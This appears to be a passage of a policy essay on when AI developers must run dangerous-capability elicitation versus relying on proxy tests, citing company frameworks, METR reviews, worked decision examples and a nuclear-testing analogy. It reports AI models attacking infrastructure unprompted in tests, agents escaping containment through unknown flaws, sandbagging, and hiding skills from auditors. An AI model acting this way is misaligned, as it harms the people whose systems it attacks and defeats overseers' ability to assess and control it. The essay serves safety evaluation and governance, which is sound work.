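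Developers can therefore base much of their argument for a minor update on proxy tasks, but only if the benchmarks leave room for higher scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a successor could not score higher even if it were much better at writing exploits.

The developer makes the first judgement about whether a risk is acceptable and sends its reasoning to the Commission, which can now run its own evaluations and restrict a model.

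California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test, so a developer could rely on training records and proxy tasks if its framework said so. The state can penalise developers for making misleading statements or failing to follow their own frameworks.

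### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process.

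In its separate framework for legal compliance, OpenAI says it starts with automated proxy tests. Some of these can help to rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. To check the results, the company may add testing by human experts and outside organisations. It treats any capability it elicits as a lower bound on what the model can do, and bases its final determination on an overall judgement rather than a single test result.

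These rules are changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

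OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Before staff can use a model outside the sandbox, the company tests whether it evades security restrictions and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. It also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model would have acted. Release requires more tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models.

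Much of this evidence concerns propensities. A model with internet access and the company's source code could do damage without any malicious user, so it matters whether the model would use exploits unprompted as well as whether it can write them. But these results may not carry over from one test to another. In OpenAI's simulations of difficult ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a different set of simulations, however, AISI found that Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

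Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that version 3, adopted in 2026, drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about risk. He adds that the company's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding rules on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended both as necessary for flexibility.

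Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines evidence about what its models can do with evidence about their alignment and monitoring, and covers a review before internal use. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

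Anthropic bases its threshold for one capability on the pace of AI progress rather than on a test score. The threshold is a doubling of the pace from before AI began to speed up the work. The company could observe this without giving a model any special task, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning" evaluations, which are meant to alert the company before a model reaches a critical capability level. Evaluators give the model scaffolding and other aids so that the results reflect what people could build with it. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response, and its own governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI and Anthropic also make this decision themselves for their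 own models.

### Acting before the answer is known

In each of these frameworks, developers can apply safeguards without proving that a model is dangerous. This is precautionary classification, in which a developer who can't rule out a capability treats the model as having it.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. The protections included filters against help with biological weapons and stronger security for the weights. The most important evidence came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using a version of the model without safeguards scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by people using only the internet. Anthropic also used expert testing and questions about biology, and concluded that Opus 4 was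 too close to the threshold to rule out that it had crossed it.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It based this decision on the system's performance on questions about biological threats and laboratory troubleshooting, and on assessments by outside experts.

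In December, OpenAI went further and announced that it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, this time in cybersecurity. Its models' success rate on hacking-competition problems had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Because the forecast was based on earlier models, OpenAI could begin preparing safeguards before it had a new model to test. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity.

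The same question arose with Astra at the Critical level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports, without giving scores, that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in hacking and in programming as an agent. The company concluded from these results and expert judgement that it couldn't rule out Critical capability.

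Without waiting for better evidence, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the weights and extended its monitoring. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that on August 18 a significant number of jobs still had to be moved to more secure systems.

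The firm finding came on September 1, 25 days after the first announcement. Because Astra might have learned from published solutions to ExploitBench, OpenAI had built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. All 20 had become public between June and August. OpenAI found that Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far fewer tokens. Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

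Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first time it had placed a model at that level.

The September tests gave much stronger evidence than the August ones, but they also produced working attacks on well-protected software. By then OpenAI had already introduced many of the safeguards. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, acting early would have caused the company some delay and used some computing power unnecessarily. Waiting for the September tests would have left a Critical model running for several more weeks under controls meant for weaker models.

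All of these decisions relied on some elicitation. Anthropic had run its trial, and OpenAI had seen Astra's results on hacking tests. Even the December forecast used scores elicited from earlier models. Precaution let the companies act after less elicitation, which is most useful when the remaining tests are slow or dangerous.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is the weak point. No evaluation sets a firm upper bound on capability, so strictly, a developer could say this of almost any model. In practice, each company decides how much doubt is enough, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. A precautionary label also doesn't show how strong the safeguards need to be, because a model just below a threshold and one far above it can get the same label.

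### How much outsiders can see

Outside evaluators can check the developer's judgement only if the developer gives them enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They propose three levels of access and match them to standards named in the code.

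| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change, or a release that depends on the result |

Grey-box access shows evaluators some of the model's internals, such as certain activations or token log-probabilities. White-box access shows them all the activations and gradients and lets them fine-tune the model. Black-box access can still be useful, particularly if the developer turns off refusals and filters and shows the model's reasoning.

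Log-probabilities help because they measure the chance of rare outputs directly. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of writing a particular exploit. An evaluator who can only sample answers would need about 100,000 of them to estimate this chance with a standard error of 10% of its value. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can give the model the exploit and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the exact chance of that one exploit.

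The case for fine-tuning is stronger still, because Che and colleagues used it to recover supposedly unlearned knowledge that their prompt attacks had missed.

The length of an outside evaluation also limits what it can test. Charnock and colleagues found that this length ranged from no evaluation before release to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to build a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

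Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. An evaluator with white-box access might leak the weights, and one who can study safety filters learns how to get past them. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. An evaluator who works for several companies might accidentally pass trade secrets between them.

Even log-probabilities can reveal a detail that a developer may keep secret, the number d of activations in a model's last layer, which is an important clue to the model's size. A fixed matrix turns these activations into token scores, so the lists of scores can vary in only d independent directions, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects enough complete lists can find d by counting these directions.

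The main technical solution Charnock and colleagues propose is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and the evaluator sends requests to read activations or fine-tune a copy there. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer's hardware, could let an evaluator run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's data. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a developer ran a calculation correctly without revealing the model. But enclaves still require everyone to be online at once, and these tools must become more efficient to work reliably on large models.

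Structured access is a good way to keep evaluators from taking the weights. It doesn't stop them from remembering how a filter works, so developers also need contracts, temporary accounts and limits on what each person can see. Other industries already give auditors access to sensitive material in this way. These arrangements take staff time, though. AISI's accident also showed that an outside tester may fail to contain a model, which is why OpenAI planned to recommend security controls to its testing partners.

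### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic shows what outsiders can conclude from different kinds of access. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tests were meant to give a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but the model solved too many of the tasks to set one. METR still judged, partly from trends and a little information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

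For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR's access doesn't fit neatly into any of Charnock and colleagues' levels, because it had black-box access to the model but a lot of information about it. Most of the evidence was indirect for METR, although Anthropic had run the benchmarks.

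In October METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" in February, after incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They attributed this less to safeguards or alignment training.

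They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for every stronger model. It also depends on an upper bound on those capabilities, which METR's own tests of Mythos 5 had failed to provide. In its report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as one of the argument's limitations that the models may be stronger than it believes.

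The October review used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team.

METR also examined the risk that models could automate AI research. For its February report, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the available tests had become too easy for its models. One person changing their answer would have moved a result by 6 percentage points. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk was very low.

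By August Anthropic was less confident but still thought it hadn't reached its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. After seeing extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

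Better access didn't make all the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

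## When is it necessary to run the dangerous behaviour?

Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards to several models before they had proof that the models were dangerous. A developer could instead keep testing until it had proof, but each round of elicitation costs money and risks an accident. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to start from the decision that a test will inform. Taken strictly, this means a test is worth its risk only if some possible result would change what the developer does.

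### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that safeguards for the exploit-writing model cost 1 unit and prevent all harm. If the model has the capability and the developer leaves it unprotected, the harm costs 20 units. When the chance of the capability is p, going without safeguards costs 20p on average, so safeguards are worth applying when

20p > 1,

or when p is above 5%.

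Suppose also that thorough elicitation finds a real capability 80% of the time and never finds one that isn't there. A success settles the matter. After a failure, the chance that the model has the capability anyway is

p′ = 0.2p / (0.2p + 1 − p).

If the developer initially puts the chance that the system has the capability at 20%, a failed attempt to elicit it lowers that chance to about 4.8%, just under the threshold, so the developer can drop the safeguards. If the initial estimate is 50%, a failed attempt lowers it only to about 17%. The developer will then apply safeguards whatever the test shows, so it has no reason to run the test.

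Being able to change the decision doesn't make a test valuable, though. Starting at 20% without a test, the developer pays 1 for safeguards. With a test, it pays 1 in the 16% of cases where elicitation succeeds, and loses 20 in the 4% where the model has the capability but elicitation misses it. The average cost is 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96, so the test saves only 0.04. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

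| Chance before the test | Best choice without a test | Chance after a failed attempt | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No safeguards | 0.4% | 0.30 |
| 5% | Either | 1.0% | 0.76 |
| 20% | Safeguards | 4.8% | 0.04 |
| 50% | Safeguards | 17% | 0 |

The last column shows the most the test can cost and still be worth running, counting staff time, computing and the average cost of accidents. If the test costs 0.1, it is worth running only when the chance is between about 0.7% and 19%. At 20% or above, the developer should apply the safeguards and skip the test.

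Doctors face the same choice when a test carries its own risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) applied this to Ugandan patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. The patients had about a 17% chance of having it, and treatment was worthwhile above about 12%. Xpert, a molecular test, detects 61% of cases in this group, so a negative result lowers the chance from 17% to about 7% and can change the decision. If the chance before testing were above about 28%, even a negative result would leave it over 12%, so the doctor should treat without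 testing. In practice, 22 of the 90 patients who started treatment had tested negative. AI developers can ignore results too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that even accurate findings are of little practical use if other priorities override them.

The 80% detection rate in the example is generous for a model that has only just become dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests ordered by the severity of the danger they can detect. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

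1 − e^(−kd),

where d is how far past the threshold the model is and k is the sensitivity of the tests. If the chance is 80% at some distance, it is only 55% at half that distance. A failed attempt would then lower 20% to about 10%, which is not enough to drop the safeguards.

The example also allows only two choices. A developer that has already decided to apply ordinary safeguards may still need to know whether its model could defeat them. Suppose that releasing a model that could do so would cause harm costing 100, and that keeping the model off the market would cost 10. If the developer thinks there is a 6% chance that the model could defeat the safeguards, the expected harm is 6, so it will release the model. It would keep the model off the market if a test showed that the model could defeat them. So a test may still affect how strong the safeguards should be, even if it can't affect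 whether to apply them.

### Combining indirect evidence

Indirect evidence can greatly change the starting chance that a model has the capability. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the model has the capability, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model doesn't. For example, if 80% of models that can write exploits pass a proxy test, and 20% of those that can't also pass, then a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a probe flags 60% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones, a flag has a ratio of 3.

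To combine independent signals, the developer converts the starting chance to odds and multiplies. A chance of 20% is odds of 0.25, and

0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3,

which is a chance of 75%. Decroo and colleagues combine symptoms, X-rays and test results in the same way, except that they add logarithms instead of multiplying.

However, the two signals may overlap. A large model trained on a lot of code might pass the proxy test and set off the probe even if it had never learned to write exploits. The developer should therefore estimate how much more often the probe flags capable models than incapable ones among those that passed the proxy test. If that ratio is 1.2 instead of 3, the odds that the model is capable are 1.2 to 1, or a chance of about 55%. If the probe adds nothing, the chance stays at the 50% estimated from the proxy test alone.

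For this developer the overlap makes no difference, because it should apply safeguards at both 50% and 75%, and neither figure is low enough for the elicitation test to be worth running. Overlap matters much more when the signals are reassuring. If the model fails the proxy test, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and if the probe detects nothing, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the two signals are independent, together they lower the probability from 20% to about 3%, which is lower than a failed attempt at elicitation could bring it. If the probe adds no information beyond the proxy test, the probability is 5.9% and the developer still needs safeguards. A developer that wants to rule out a capability from indirect evidence therefore has to show that its signals are independent. Ren and colleagues found that scores on hazardous knowledge closely track general ability, which suggests that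 the signals often won't be independent.

### Where the ratios come from

The calibration argument for elicitation is that every indirect method depends on someone having already observed how other systems behave. Nobody can learn that 80% of capable models pass a proxy test without already knowing which models are capable. Forecasters need past scores, and a probe needs labelled examples. Even the absence of exploits from the training data is informative only because people have seen what models trained without something can't do. Indirect evidence therefore weakens as a new system becomes less like the ones people have observed directly.

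Suppose there is an even chance that the proxy test no longer tracks exploit-writing in a new kind of model, in which case the model would fail it half the time regardless of its ability. A failure then lowers the probability that the model can write exploits from 20% to only about 12%, instead of 5.9%. The developer may not notice the change, because the test still runs and produces a score.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that testing for precursor capabilities could fail to give advance warning. A precursor may appear so soon before the dangerous capability that both emerge between two evaluations, or a common cause, such as a better way of getting models to use tools, may produce both at once. Claude Mythos Preview beat the forecasts by about seven months, which shows that a well-fitted trend can fail when a developer most needs it.

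Direct tests also need calibration, but only when they fail to elicit the capability. The 80% detection rate is an estimate that evaluators could get only by testing models with known abilities, such as the password-locked ones.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons are a well-known case of trying to do without direct tests. The United States conducted 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), and has conducted none since. The directors of its weapons laboratories still assess the warheads every year and report whether a test is needed.

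*Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) describes how the United States assesses its nuclear weapons without test explosions. Scientists examine ageing parts, test components and materials, and simulate the explosion on computers. They check the simulations against records of past explosions and compare the remaining uncertainty with the margin before a weapon would fail. Reviewers from a rival laboratory independently analyse the same data. The country also runs subcritical experiments, which implode real plutonium in arrangements that can't sustain a chain reaction. It had run 34 of these by August 2025.

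Miller, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, writes that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", even when the United States was still running them. The tests were too few to cover all the conditions a weapon might meet, and almost none used a weapon exactly as the military would. So experts combined the results with simulations, component tests and judgement. The simulations once needed different adjustments for different tests within one family of designs, but they can now match whole categories of warhead, often without significant adjustment.

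Miller is answering Mark Schneider, who compares the programme to putting aircraft into service without flying them and says that the laboratories now have a vested interest in it. Miller did help to design the programme, but in 1992 he told Congress that the country wasn't ready for stricter limits on testing, so he has at least changed his mind to follow the evidence. The argument continues, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that President Trump has threatened to resume testing, after American accusations, so far unconfirmed, that Russia and China have carried out very small tests.

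Miller considers the method valid as long as changes to a weapon stay well grounded in the record of past tests and leave enough margin. The National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to compress capsules of fusion fuel, shows what can happen outside that record. When scientists planned it, their best simulations suggested that it could ignite the fuel. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reported that it still hadn't, partly because tiny imperfections distorted the capsules far more than anyone had expected. Even a plastic support 110 billionths of a metre thick had a substantial effect. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, so the simulations were right that it was possible. But they badly underestimated how hard it would be, even though the same community had spent decades checking its codes against real explosions.

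AI developers have much less information to work from. Physicists can write down equations for a warhead and measure the properties of its materials, but nobody has equations that predict from a model's weights whether it can write an exploit. Most work on American warheads has involved refurbishing old designs, while AI companies release new models every few months with different training methods and data. According to Miller, weapons designers used explosive tests mainly to find out whether untested concepts would work. The closest AI equivalent to a refurbished warhead is a minor update to a model that evaluators have already tested thoroughly.

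Weapons scientists mostly need to show that a device will work, whereas an AI developer usually wants to show that its model can't do something. Weapons scientists can redesign a device to increase its margin. For an AI developer, the equivalent margin is how far the model falls below the dangerous level, and the leading models are no longer far below it. Unlike a warhead, a model may also behave differently because it recognises a test.

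Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons favour testing AI. Miller estimates that the 1985 nuclear testing budget would be about $1.6 billion in today's money, half of what the weapons agency now spends on research, testing and engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168. Evaluators can repeat a run as often as they like, whereas the United States never exploded any one weapon design often enough to give meaningful statistics.

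### When indirect evidence is enough

Indirect evidence is enough when a model is so unlikely to have the capability that a test isn't worth running, or so likely to have it that failing a test wouldn't change the conclusion. A small model is unlikely to have the capability if it closely resembles others that failed to show it under thorough elicitation. The developer of a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra can assume that the new model is at least as good at hacking, but may still need tests to find out whether the existing safeguards remain sufficient.

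Minor updates to tested models usually don't require running the dangerous behaviour either, provided that the update didn't teach the model anything related to the danger. Forecasts can help check for deliberate underperformance. Redwood Research suggests that it might make a model's scores depart from the trend of earlier models, so a score well below the forecast is a reason to try harder to elicit the capability. A score on the trend is weaker evidence that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, because nobody can predict most dangerous skills precisely.

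A developer can also choose safeguards that work the same way however capable the AI system is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample safety case for an AI agent that might underperform on purpose. It relies on physical safeguards and on checking the code that the agent produces. This approach is attractive for a robot behind a fence but harder to arrange for an agent skilled at hacking, since the agents that reached Hugging Face escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

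### When a simulated or partial run is enough

A simulated run is enough when the simulation preserves whatever makes the real task difficult. This is fairly easy for an exploit, because a copy of the target program behaves like the original. A company network is harder to copy, because its staff and defenders are part of what makes it difficult to attack.

If the developer would apply the same safeguards to any model that gains control of a program, it can also end the test at that point, before the model builds a complete attack. The subcritical experiments similarly stop short of a chain reaction.

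In biology, evaluators can usually justify only a substitute for the dangerous behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that they can't let amateurs try to build a biological weapon, so they rely on proxy tasks and act while the system's capabilities are still some way below the dangerous level.

Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes a test much closer to the real task. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure laboratory resembling one in a garage, and about three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have help from an AI system, while the rest would have only the internet. A trusted team working with law enforcement could carry out the most hazardous steps, such as getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make.

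Such a trial would run nearly the whole chain without producing a weapon. It would not show how much harder a dangerous virus is to make, and Righetti admits that people might disagree about whether a 5% success rate is alarming. Its results would also apply only to novices. CSIS explains that a state programme may already have the materials and skills that a novice lacks, so the same model can create very different risks in the two cases.

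### When only full elicitation will do

Full elicitation, a best-effort attempt at the whole task, is necessary when a model might plausibly have a dangerous capability and the developer wants to do something that would be safe only if the model lacked it.

Running the dangerous behaviour is most clearly necessary before publishing a capable model's weights, since the developer can't take them back and users can remove the safeguards. Suppose the harm from publishing a model with the dangerous capability would be 100 times as great as the loss from holding the weights back. The developer should then publish only if the chance that the model has the capability is below 1%. If that chance is initially 20%, a failed attempt to elicit the capability lowers it enough only if the method would have found the capability at least 96% of the time if the model had it. OpenAI sought this kind of evidence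 through malicious fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models.

Running the dangerous behaviour is also necessary with a new kind of model, because the track record that supports the indirect methods may not apply to it. The same is true of a model that may be hiding one narrow skill. In AISI's auditing game, the model Oak hid such a skill, and demonstrations of other tasks didn't bring it out. Somebody also has to elicit the capability from some models to keep the indirect methods calibrated. It makes sense to use the weakest models that have it, and to share the results so that not every company has to repeat the work.

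Sometimes only full elicitation would show whether a system has a dangerous capability, but nobody should carry it out, as with making a real biological weapon. The developer then has to keep its safeguards until indirect evidence brings the chance that the system has the capability below the threshold, even if that means keeping them permanently.

### The case for more testing

The worked example assumes that one developer makes the decision and accepts its own estimates. In practice, the developer may have to convince a board, a government or its competitors. Two overlapping signals that put the chance that the system has the capability at 55% are more than enough for a developer with a 5% threshold, but a government that will impose expensive rules only above 90% would need to see a working exploit.

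Righetti argues that with most current tests, a model's failure suggests that it is safe, but a success does little to show that it is dangerous, so people respond to each success by asking for a harder test. If a dangerous model arrives while they are still arguing over tests, nobody will have evidence strong enough to justify a pause. Righetti proposes that experts and decision-makers agree beforehand on tests so realistic that a success would clearly justify costly action. Agreeing beforehand would also make the tests more valuable, because everyone would have committed to acting on the results.

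*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts this with the position of Miotti and Wasil, who would make developers provide positive evidence that a model is safe. That rule removes the need for a frightening demonstration, but it doesn't necessarily reduce testing, because a developer that wanted to avoid expensive safeguards would have to try thoroughly to elicit dangerous capabilities and fail.

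Better tests also make testing worthwhile in more cases. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, and that trials of human uplift should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. With that detection rate in the worked example, a failed attempt would lower the probability that the system has the capability from 50% to about 4.8%, instead of 17%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes elicitation as necessary for assessing certain hazards.

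### The case for less, and for not running the system

People who favour less testing can accept this arithmetic but dispute its inputs. After the accidents of July 2026, hacking tests look more dangerous than most evaluators had assumed. The Singapore Consensus adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. Research on detection can have the same problem. A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, asks whether building parts of a dangerous capability to recognise it is hazardous, since code researchers post online may end up in the training data of later models.

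Testing can also create false confidence. Miller argues that a few demonstration explosions would probably go as planned and might make weapons designers overconfident. Similarly, if a model doesn't show a dangerous capability in a hasty test, its developer may treat that result as much stronger evidence than it is, and so may be in a worse position than a developer that ran no test and kept its safeguards.

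Barnett and Thiergart object that even testers who can outdo any human attacker might miss abilities that a misaligned model would use on its own. For that risk, testing a finished model may come too late, because training it and using it inside the company could already have led to a loss of control. They conclude that evaluations can show the latest point at which people must act, but that nobody should wait for the results before acting.

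The worked example left out the option of not building or running the system. Suppose that no safeguard would work against a certain capability, that the harm would be a loss of 1,000, and that giving up the system would be a loss of 30. Giving it up is the better choice whenever the chance of the capability is above 3%. If the developer starts with an estimate of 20%, a failed attempt at elicitation would lower it only to 4.8%, which is still above 3%, so the developer should give up the system without testing it.

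However, one developer giving up its system doesn't prevent the harm if a competitor builds a similar one. The developer still loses 30, but avoids much less than 1,000. A government, or several acting together, could stop the competitor too, and so would have a stronger reason than any single company to choose this option. A developer that has already trained the system can store the weights securely instead of deleting them, and run the test once it has better containment or a more sensitive method. The United States similarly keeps the ability to resume nuclear testing within two to three years.
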